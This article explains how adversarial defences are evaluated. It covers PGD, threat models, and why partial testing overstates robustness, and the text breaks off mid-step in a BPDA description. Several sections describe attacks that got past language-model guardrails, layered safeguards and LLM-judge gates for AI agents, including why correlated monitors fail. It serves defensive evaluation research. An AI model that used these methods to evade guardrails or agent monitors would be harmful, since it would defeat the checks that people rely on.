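# End-to-end evaluation of adversarial defences, and how partial testing overstates robustness

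## Adversarial attacks, defences and what a robustness figure means

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial defence is everything a builder adds to or changes in the system to make it robust, taken together as it runs. It may be a different training method, a filter that cleans inputs before they reach the model, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or some combination. Researchers usually report a defence's strength as a percentage, which depends heavily on how good the attack was and whether it targeted the whole system (an end-to-end evaluation) or only part of it.

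### One image and a limit on the change

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images, points out that a person sees no difference between them.

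The noise was calculated from the gradient of the network's loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient gives, for each number in the picture, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every number by the same tiny amount in that direction. They also offered an explanation of why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. Shifting each input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. With random noise of the same size, the effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

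An attack is trivial if the attacker can change the picture without limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Image researchers therefore choose a measure of distance, called a norm, and a maximum distance ε. The norm ball is the set of all pictures within ε of the original.

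The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one number, often with a limit of ε = 8/255. A digital picture usually stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. This limit lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every number at once, and even a 32-by-32-pixel image from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 3,072 of them.

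This limit is a convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that it matches real threats poorly, but defend it as precise enough to support careful work. They also think a defence that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A size limit matters little for malicious software, since the altered file only has to keep working and doing harm.

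### What the attacker wants and knows

The limit on how much an attacker can change an input is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, what they can change and what they want to achieve. Some attackers want any wrong answer, and others want a particular one. In malware detection, the only error that matters is classifying a harmful file as harmless. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

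The most disputed part of a threat model is how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker with this access can search for adversarial examples through repeated queries, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the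 attacker knows the architecture but not the trained weights.

### The standard attack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual starting point for a white-box attack under the ℓ∞ limit. It repeats the step that produced the gibbon, with smaller moves and a correction after each one. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the attacker starts at a random point in the norm ball and repeats:

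```
x_{i+1} = Proj_B( x_i + α · sign( ∇L(x_i, y) ) )
```

- x_i is the picture after i steps, and y is the correct label.
- L(x_i, y) is the loss, which is high when the model's answer is far from y.
- ∇L(x_i, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The model's weights stay fixed.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so that every number in the picture moves by the same amount.
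- α is the step size.
- B is the norm ball around the original picture, and Proj_B pulls the result back inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm this just means clipping each number to within ε of where it began.

The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

The evaluator wants to know the highest loss anywhere in the ball. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, so evaluators use PGD to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues gave some grounds for trusting this approximation. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they tested ordinary networks and networks they had trained on PGD examples, so their findings may not apply to a defence built from other components.

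### Three rates, and why one of them is an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system handles correctly under the attack used. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The two need not add up to 100%, because the system also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

Evaluations of a system that can reject inputs should also report its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that its detector or filter wrongly rejects. A detector that rejected everything would stop every attack but be useless, so a robustness figure for such a system means little without this rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless inputs a day rejects 10,000 of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off over the whole range of rejection thresholds, since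 results at a single threshold can make the defence look better than it is.

Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much robust accuracy depends on the attack. They trained a network on PGD examples to defend it, then attacked it in several ways under the same perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Where the attacker got the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An undefended version of the network | 86.0% |
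| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy of the defended network | 64.2% |
| Single step | The defended network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended network itself | 45.8% |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row it gets 54.2% of the images wrong, but it got 12.7% wrong before the attack, so the attack turned roughly 48% of its correct answers into wrong ones. A paper could report either 54.2% or 48% as the success rate, so readers have to check which one it uses.

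The true robust accuracy on these images is the share for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. If an attack succeeds on an image, the adversarial example it finds proves that such a change exists. If it fails, another attack might still succeed, as the longer PGD run did on images that had withstood the shorter one. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. The 45.8% in the table is the tightest of the six limits, but the true figure could be lower.

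Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing helps little, since an attacker searches for failures that random inputs rarely hit. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness by showing that no change within ε alters the answer on a given input. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover only the inputs examined, and that in 2019 the best unproved defences had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything provable.

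Later evaluations suggest that measured robustness is often much higher than true robustness. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe a decade in which later evaluations showed most seemingly effective defences to be flawed, and warn that research on language models risks repeating this pattern.

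### Attacks that ignore the defence

The 86.0% in the table comes from an oblivious attack, which ignores the defence. The attacker built adversarial examples against an undefended network and hoped they would also fool the defended one. They rarely did, so anyone who stopped testing there would have reported an almost perfect defence.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. The attacker considers why existing attacks might fail against that defence, then changes the loss, search method or settings accordingly. Running a well-known attack with its default settings does not count, even if it is the strongest available, because its designers tuned it on other targets. Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. PGD can then fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Carlini and colleagues consider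 tests against non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility".

Trying adaptive attacks is not enough either. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose creators tried them rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences, and the creators of almost all of these had tried adaptive attacks.

### Should the attacker know the design?

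Testing a defence with adaptive attacks means assuming that the attacker knows how it works. This assumption comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how the system works. Only the key has to stay secret, because it can be replaced in minutes if it leaks, whereas replacing a leaked design may take years.

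Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow the defender some secrets, if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. New random numbers generated for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Many practitioners think this sets the wrong standard. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not made adversarial defences a priority. In one of their cases, which NIST recounts, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.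 *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the objection to systems that monitor network traffic for intruders, where outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or easily query it. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers attack stand-alone models, while a real adversary faces a whole pipeline.

This seems right as a description of most attacks so far. It is a weaker guide to what a defence can withstand, because attackers may later learn more about the system, or may already know more than the defender assumes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail scans attachments. One component, a neural network called Magika, identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right specialised scanner. Google had published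 Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so outsiders had white-box access to part of a production system. By changing 13 bytes in places where the file would still work, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail's real pipeline to a second account of their own, though this was a single demonstration and required removing the file's .pdf extension.

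The same study measured how much secrecy helps the defender. With 10 changed bytes, the attacker's success rate fell from 90% with Magika's production weights to 35% with only a retrained copy. Training more substitute models and attacking them jointly recovered much of that loss. Secrecy therefore makes attacks harder, and Nasr and colleagues went on to build a partly secret defence, which Gmail adopted. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

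A figure obtained against an attacker who doesn't know the defence can be useful, but it can become outdated as attackers learn more, even if the defence stays the same. A defence that is robust to an attacker with full knowledge is also robust to attackers who know less, but the reverse does not follow. The objection is reasonable when applied to the limit on perturbation size, because cropping and blurring can easily take a picture outside the norm ball. Testing a deployed system only with PGD would therefore miss the attacks its operators are most likely to meet.

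### A defence is usually several parts

Gmail's scanner is typical in being an assembly. A simple version of the pattern looks like this:

```
input --> [ filter ] --> [ model ] --> [ detector ] --> output
              |                             |
              v                             v
           reject                        reject
```

The filter cleans the input or refuses it, the model produces an answer, and the detector decides whether to release that answer. An attack has to get one input past all three, which seems to favour the defender. But the parts also affect one another, since the filter may change the input before the model receives it. Their errors also accumulate. If the filter and the detector each wrongly reject 1% of the harmless inputs sent to the system, the whole system rejects between 1% and 2% of them, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

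Gmail first checks a file for known malware signatures, then uses file-type routers to send it to a specialised scanner. In the attack by Nasr and colleagues, Magika misidentified the file, so the PDF scanner never received it and they did not have to fool it. The scanner's detection rate on PDFs therefore did not affect the result.

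## What an end-to-end evaluation involves

An end-to-end evaluation treats a multi-part system like Gmail's scanner as a single function, D, which takes an input and returns the system's final output. That output may be a label, an answer or a refusal. The evaluator attacks D and counts a success only when the final output is one the attacker wanted.

### The quantity and its upper limits

The worst-case robustness of D is the expected share of inputs for which no permitted change makes D fail:

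```
R(D) = E_(x,y) [ min over x' in B(x) of  s( D(x'), y ) ]
```

- x is an ordinary input, y is its correct label, and E averages over such pairs.
- B(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, for example the norm ball.
- s is 1 if the system handled the input correctly and 0 if the attacker succeeded.

The minimum is 0 if any permitted version of x defeats D. Carlini and colleagues give a more general measure, the expected value of the largest loss an attacker can cause. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, R(D) is one minus that expected value.

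Since the true minimum is usually out of reach, the evaluator runs an attack A, which returns one permitted version A(x) of each input. For every such attack:

```
R(D) ≤ E_(x,y) [ s( D(A(x)), y ) ]
```

This holds however A found its input, because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member. An attack made against the classifier alone therefore gives a valid upper limit on R(D), provided the evaluator runs the resulting inputs through all of D. The limit may be very loose, though, because the attack was not designed to get past the other parts.

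A score for one part alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on R(D). A classifier may fail on every adversarial example while a detector behind it rejects them all. And however good Gmail's PDF scanner was, it could not stop a file that Magika had sent elsewhere.

An evaluator with several attacks should combine them input by input, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack defeats D on half of the images and a second attack defeats it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but D does not withstand both attacks on any image, so the upper limit on its robust accuracy is 0%.

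### The boundary and the success criterion

The evaluator first decides what belongs to D and sets the threat model. D should contain everything between the attacker's input and the final output, including resizing steps, thresholds and any fallback. Each part should receive the same input it would receive in deployment.

This last condition is easy to break by accident. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail, a classifier that reads requests and blocks harmful ones before they reach a language model. The attacks disguised each harmful request, for instance as a code-completion task. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 requests when given the disguised text that an attacker would send, and 98 when given the plain requests behind the disguise. A deployed guardrail never receives the plain request, but some test code supplies it because the code has only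 one field for the prompt and cannot distinguish the two versions.

Next, the evaluator writes one success criterion for the whole system. For a classifier with a detector, the attacker succeeds if the label is wrong and the detector does not reject the input. In other systems, some outcomes are harder to classify. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied gates for AI agents, which check each action an agent proposes before it runs. A gate could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the decision to a human. One gate, a language model acting as a judge, answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if "review" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it counted as a miss. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Whether "review" should count as a catch depends on whether a human reviewer is actually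 there, so the evaluator should decide this before seeing any results.

### A loss that agrees with the criterion

The criterion only shows whether an attack succeeded, so it gives the search little guidance until one does. The search also needs a loss, a number that shows which of two failed attempts came closer. Tramèr and colleagues say this loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always indicates a stronger attack. If it is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can maximise it without finding a working attack.

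Take a classifier with a detector. Let m_c be the amount by which the highest wrong-class score exceeds the correct-class score, and let m_d be the amount by which the detector's suspicion score falls below its threshold. An attack succeeds exactly when both are positive. Here are two made-up candidates:

| Candidate | m_c | m_d | Sum | Smaller of the two | Succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 4 | −1 | No |
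| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Maximising the sum of the two scores selects A, because a very confident wrong label outweighs being detected. Maximising the smaller score selects B instead. The smaller score is positive exactly when the attack works, although it may be hard to optimise if the two scores have very different scales.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that adds a dummy class for each real class. Training steers adversarial examples into the dummy version of their true class, and the system converts dummy classes back to real ones before it answers. If an attacker pushes a picture of a cat into "dummy cat", the system therefore still answers "cat". Ordinary attacks try to raise any other score above the one for "cat", and "dummy cat" is the easiest to raise. To change the answer, an attacker has to make some third class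 score higher than both.

AutoAttack, a widely used suite of automatic attacks, left this defence with 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,900 steps. With a loss that targeted both the true class and its twin, Yu and colleagues reduced this to 32.01% in 100 steps and 29.52% in 1,000. When they ran a 100-step attack with the same step schedule and momentum but a loss aimed only at the true class, robust accuracy was 65.14%, so most of the difference seems to come from the loss rather than a better optimiser. The gap was smaller for a version of the defence trained with a different method, whose robust accuracy fell from 50.18% to 39.83%.

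Consistency of the loss function is a guideline rather than a requirement. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that took a majority vote of three models. They first tried a loss that averaged the models' outputs because it was simple, and it broke the defence even though they knew it was inconsistent.

### Searching freely, scoring strictly

The search should then take account of every part of the defence. Suppose a filter p cleans the picture before the classifier f receives it. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

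```
∇_x L( f(p(x)) ) = J_p(x)^T · ∇_z L( f(z) ),  at z = p(x)
```

where J_p(x) is the matrix of rates at which the filter's outputs change with its inputs. An attacker who ignores the filter leaves out this matrix and computes the classifier's gradient at x instead of p(x). The resulting change may be one that the filter removes. If a part has no usable gradient, the evaluator can put a smooth approximation in its place during the search.

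An attack can also search against the whole system without using gradients. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model: two filters based on text statistics, two probes that read the model's internal activations, a separate classifier called a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a vote over slightly scrambled copies of the prompt. Their attack evolved a population of prompts over 30 generations. It ran the checks that needed little compute on every candidate and ranked any prompt that passed them above any that did not. Blocked prompts stayed in the population so that later prompts could be built from them. The guard model needed too much compute to run on every candidate, so they ran it in rounds on the most promising prompts and chose the final prompt only from those that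 passed it.

Scoring is a separate step with stricter rules. While searching for an input, the evaluator may remove a part of the system, replace it, fix its random numbers or attack it alone, because the inequality holds however A found its input. To score the final input, the evaluator must run it through the complete system, exactly as the system operates, with fresh random numbers.

Running the full defence can be harder than it sounds. Developers tend to write evaluation code for speed, so Carlini and colleagues ask them to release a one-line script that runs the full defence on a given input. A service run by another company can also change during the test. Yang requested a particular model for one of the judges and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model handled each call.

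Tramèr and colleagues tell evaluators to attack the full defence, but also to find the one or two parts that matter most and target those. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the second concerns the search for adversarial examples, which is separate from testing them on the full defence. Complex defences often have many parts that contribute little, and including them all in the search makes the loss harder to optimise. One defence they studied combined three networks, four scoring terms and a detector. They targeted a single scoring term, and the detector caught only 10% of the resulting adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, although the search had ignored it. The rest count as successful attacks because they got through the complete defence. If the detector had caught nearly all of the examples, the evaluators would have learned only that they needed another attack. They did later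 build one that included the detector.

### An illustration with 100 images

In a hypothetical example, developers test a defence consisting of a classifier and a detector on 100 images. A standard attack on the classifier succeeds on all 100. The developers then pass the adversarial examples to the detector, which flags 90, so they report that the defence is 90% robust.

A second team attacks the classifier and detector jointly, within the same perturbation limit. For 85 of the 100 images, it finds an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. The defence's robustness on the full set of images is therefore at most 15%.

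Both figures come from scoring the complete defence, and both are correct as upper limits on its robustness, but the first was wrongly presented as an estimate. The standard attack searched for inputs that fooled the classifier, and its objective did not favour those that would also evade the detector. The 90% is therefore how often the detector flags the output of one particular attack.

Even 15% may be too high. If the standard attack's ten successes include four images that the joint attack missed, the two attacks together defeat the defence on 89 images and the limit falls to 11%.

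### Harmless inputs and missing parts

The evaluator also has to measure how many harmless inputs the assembled system rejects. Adding up the parts' separate rejections can give the wrong total, because one part may change what another receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each safeguard separately on 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own. The likely causes were the system prompt and the vote over scrambled copies, both of which alter how the model generates its answer.

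Finally, the evaluator removes parts one at a time to find out what each contributes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests against the undefended model and on 2% against all seven safeguards. Without the guard model, the rate rose to 57%. The guard model alone held it to 3%, so the other six safeguards added little detectable protection.

Each version of a defence with a part removed needs its own attack. An attack tuned to the full defence may not be the best one against the remaining parts, so reusing it could overstate their robustness. Removing a part can also make a system more robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, were less robust than adversarial training alone.

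### Why three 10% filters need not make 0.1%

Developers have good reasons to use several layers of defence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes layered protection as a standard principle in safety-critical engineering, and notes that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. However, it is difficult to work out how much protection the layers provide together.

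If three filters each let through 10% of attacks when tested separately, anywhere from 0% to 10% of attacks could get past all three. The total is 10% if the filters all miss the same attacks. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.1%, but for that calculation the second rate should be measured only on attacks that passed the first filter, and the third only on attacks that passed the first two.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that redundant barriers are not necessarily independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that if two redundant components tend to fail together, the chance that both fail is higher than the product of their failure rates.

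For two filters, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relationship:

```
P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ · sqrt( p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2) )
```

Here p1 and p2 are the filters' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two filters that each have a 10% miss rate, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 raises it from 1% to 5.5%.

Correlations of roughly this size occur in practice. In Yang's tests of agent gates, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed it 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Yang calculates that this pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. Using judges from different companies helped little.

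Pairing a judge with a different kind of gate worked much better. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and the patterns and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently. However, a layer can fail independently of the others and still be weak, as the patterns missed 52.9% of a separate set of actions that they were not written to cover, many involving cloud systems.

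No attacker adapted to the gates in Yang's tests, so even the encouraging result is weak evidence about the worst case. An attacker can choose which attacks to try, rather than sampling them at random. If three filters were independent and only one attempt in 1,000 got past them all, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learned from each failure would probably do better.

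Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an adaptive attacker. They first attacked each safeguard separately and counted the harmful requests on which every one of them had failed. Then they attacked the safeguards as an assembled system. These were the attack success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Safeguards | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured on the assembled system | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
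| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text-statistics filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both activation probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One text filter and the vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

In every row, the prediction overstated the defence's strength. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards together improved on the best single one, but by 7 percentage points rather than the predicted 17. When the same six were used with Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, they let through 6.3% of attacks rather than the predicted 1.3%.

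Randomness in the attack's search may explain much of this gap. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model each succeeded about 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62. The two-filter formula then predicts that both runs succeed on only 67% of requests. Comparing separate attacks would therefore show about 7 points of "protection" even with no safeguard, because it requires two searches to succeed, while an attacker facing the real system needs only one. Those 7 points are close to the gap for each pair in the table.

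### Thirteen defences attacked in full

Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study of thirteen defences, all from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, is the best-known test of whether published evaluations meet this standard. They chose defences that each illustrated a distinct idea clearly, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they initially selected, rather than only those they broke.

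For each defence, the evaluators read the paper and source code, listed possible weaknesses in the original evaluation, and built an attack to test them. They kept to the threat model under which the developers had claimed robustness. Developers who had tried adaptive attacks had often reused one that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

The attacks succeeded against all thirteen defences and reduced most of the defended models to the accuracy of a baseline without the defence, though a few kept some robustness. The developers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and the developers of the other did not reply. The attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, so the developers could have found these weaknesses with existing tools.

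Partial testing was a common problem but not the only one. Tramèr and colleagues identified attacking the full defence as a theme in seven of their thirteen cases, targeting an important part in six, and using a consistent loss in five. Some cases had more than one of these themes, and two had none. In one of those two, larger steps, more iterations and a few repeats were enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to 7%.

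The result shows that acceptance at a leading conference was poor evidence of robustness. It does not imply that every defence published at the time would have failed, because the thirteen defences were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that a fixed set of attacks could solve the problem, since for any attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops it.

### Cost, and finding the part that failed

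One objection to end-to-end evaluation is the effort it takes. The evaluator has to get the whole system running, understand every part and design an attack for that particular combination. Much of this effort is avoidable. Carlini and colleagues report that in one earlier study of published defences, rebuilding the defences took the researchers five times as long as attacking them. Working code from the developers would have saved most of that time. A well-designed attack can also need less computation than a generic one. Yu and colleagues, for example, outperformed AutoAttack with about a fiftieth of its steps.

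The objection is stronger when the defence is slow. One detector in the 2020 study ran its own attack on every input, so finding a single adversarial example by straightforward search took several minutes. Evaluators with a limited budget may have to settle for a partial attack, but they can still score it on the whole system and report the result as an upper limit on robustness.

Another objection is that a single score for the whole system hides which part stopped the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues show this by comparing two guardrails in front of the same model, with the harmful requests written inside images. The two systems looked similarly safe, with 100 out of 100 requests refused using the first guardrail and 91 using the second. The first guardrail had blocked 99 of the requests. The second could read only text, so it had blocked none, and the model itself had produced all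 91 refusals. The second system would have been much less safe with a model that refused less.

Evaluators can fix this problem and still test the whole system. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message instead of the model's response, so Zhang and colleagues could separate the guardrail's refusals from the model's own by searching the saved outputs for that message, without running the system again.

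Testing parts separately helps find faults quickly, but it is a poor guide to what each part adds to the whole defence. Yang extended the fixed text patterns by adding rules for cloud systems, which cut the patterns' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss. But the extra rules caught none of the dangerous actions that any combination of three judges had missed.

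## Input preprocessing tested apart from the classifier

Many defences proposed for image classifiers in the late 2010s added only a preprocessor, which cleans or transforms each picture before the classifier receives it. Some preprocessors were ordinary image operations, such as JPEG compression or rounding colours to fewer levels. Others deleted random pixels and filled in the gaps, or used a neural network to remove noise. The approach was attractive because adversarial perturbations are faint and finely tuned, so a mild disturbance might ruin them and still leave the object recognisable. Developers could also add a preprocessor to an existing classifier.

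### Cleaning adversarial examples made for another system

Developers usually ran an attack on the bare classifier f, passed the resulting adversarial examples through the preprocessor p, and reported how many of them f then classified correctly. The attack therefore maximised one loss, while the deployed system had another:

```
loss the attack maximised:       L( f(x'), y )
loss of the deployed system:     L( f(p(x')), y )
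```

The measured accuracy is only a loose upper limit on robust accuracy, because the search for adversarial inputs ignored the preprocessing step p. An attacker who knows about p can instead run the search on f(p(x)), where f is the classifier.

Attacking the preprocessor and classifier together is sometimes enough to defeat a defence. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) examined a defence that placed a denoising network in front of an ImageNet classifier. Its developers acknowledged that they had tested it only against oblivious attacks. The denoiser was an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could compute gradients through it. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%, with a smaller perturbation limit than the developers had used.

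Carlini and David Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker a year earlier to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak attacker. Developers then began presenting security against this attacker as an achievement. Athalye and Carlini call such security "not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

### The robust sparse Fourier transform

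Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, proposed a preprocessor with a mathematical guarantee. They assumed an attacker who can change at most t pixels, each by any amount. This is called an ℓ0 limit, and an attack within it is more like a sticker on a road sign than a faint haze over the whole picture.

A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, and a few of these patterns usually carry most of the content. The method relies on this, as does JPEG compression. For MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Bafna and colleagues kept only the 40 largest coefficients (the weights on the patterns) and trained the classifier on the compressed pictures. Compression alone does not repair an attacked picture, because a single extreme pixel affects many coefficients. The preprocessor is therefore meant to separate the picture from the corruption.

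Let y be the picture the system receives, made up of a clean picture x and a corruption e that is zero except at t pixels or fewer. The algorithm starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two updates:

```
c_{i+1} = top_k( F·(y − e_i) )
e_{i+1} = top_t( y − F⁻¹·c_i )
```

- F converts a picture into coefficients, and F⁻¹ converts them back.
- c_i is the current estimate of the clean picture's coefficients.
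- e_i is the current estimate of the corruption.
- top_k keeps the k largest entries, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. top_t does the same with t entries.

The first update subtracts the suspected corruption and keeps the strongest patterns. The second compares the received picture with the reconstruction and treats the t pixels that differ most as corrupted. After the last round, the classifier receives F⁻¹·c.

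Bafna and colleagues proved that the output is close to the compressed original whichever pixels the attacker picks. However, the proof requires t to be at most a constant times n/k, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST, n/k is about 20 and the proof's constant is far below 1, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes 55 pixels. A reconstruction close to the original can also be misclassified, and Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that a few adversarial examples might remain within the reconstruction error.

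They ran the usual partial test, attacking the classifier with JSMA, an existing ℓ0 attack, and then running the correction algorithm on the results. With 55 pixels changed, accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.7% to 31.1%, and the correction raised it to 77.7%. They considered an attacker who would reverse-engineer the algorithm, but thought it unclear how anyone could do this, "as our defense is non-differentiable". They suggested random starting values as a precaution but left them out of the experiments because no existing attack targeted their defence.

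Tramèr and colleagues doubted the result before attacking the defence, because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit is enough to make people read it as a different digit. A classifier could hardly be right on over 75% of images after 55 pixels had been changed. They also found that the preprocessor was differentiable after all. F is a matrix multiplication, and top_k leaves the entries it keeps unchanged, so gradients can flow back through both. They only had to rewrite the algorithm in a library that computes gradients automatically.

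They then ran Carlini and Wagner's 2017 ℓ0 attack, which searches for the smallest set of pixels that will change the answer, on the preprocessor and classifier together without further modification. The median number of changed pixels was 14.8, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended model. Half of the pictures therefore needed no more than about a quarter of the 55 changes that the defence had supposedly withstood, so its robust accuracy at 55 pixels is at most 50%. The comparison with 15 is rough because that figure comes from a different network, but it gives no sign that the preprocessor made the attack harder.

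### When the gradient is missing

Bafna and colleagues were wrong that their preprocessor lacks a usable gradient, but some preprocessors do lack one. Suppose a preprocessor rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 99, 100 and 101 all become 96. A tiny change to a value of 100 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who may change each value by up to 8 can raise the 100 to 108, which the preprocessor rounds to 112. This changes the classifier's input by 16, twice as much as the attacker changed the pixel.

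This is an example of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied the cases where masking follows from the defence's design, and found three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
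- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically because the defence runs a long loop of computations.

For shattered gradients they developed backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. An exact attack would use the chain rule and multiply the classifier's gradient by J_p, the preprocessor's matrix of rates of change. BPDA uses the matrix of a smooth stand-in, q, which behaves roughly like p:

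```
∇_x L( f(p(x)), y )  ≈  J_q(x)^T · ∇_z L( f(z), y ),  at z = p(x)
```

One step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the current picture x through the real preprocessor to get z = p(x).
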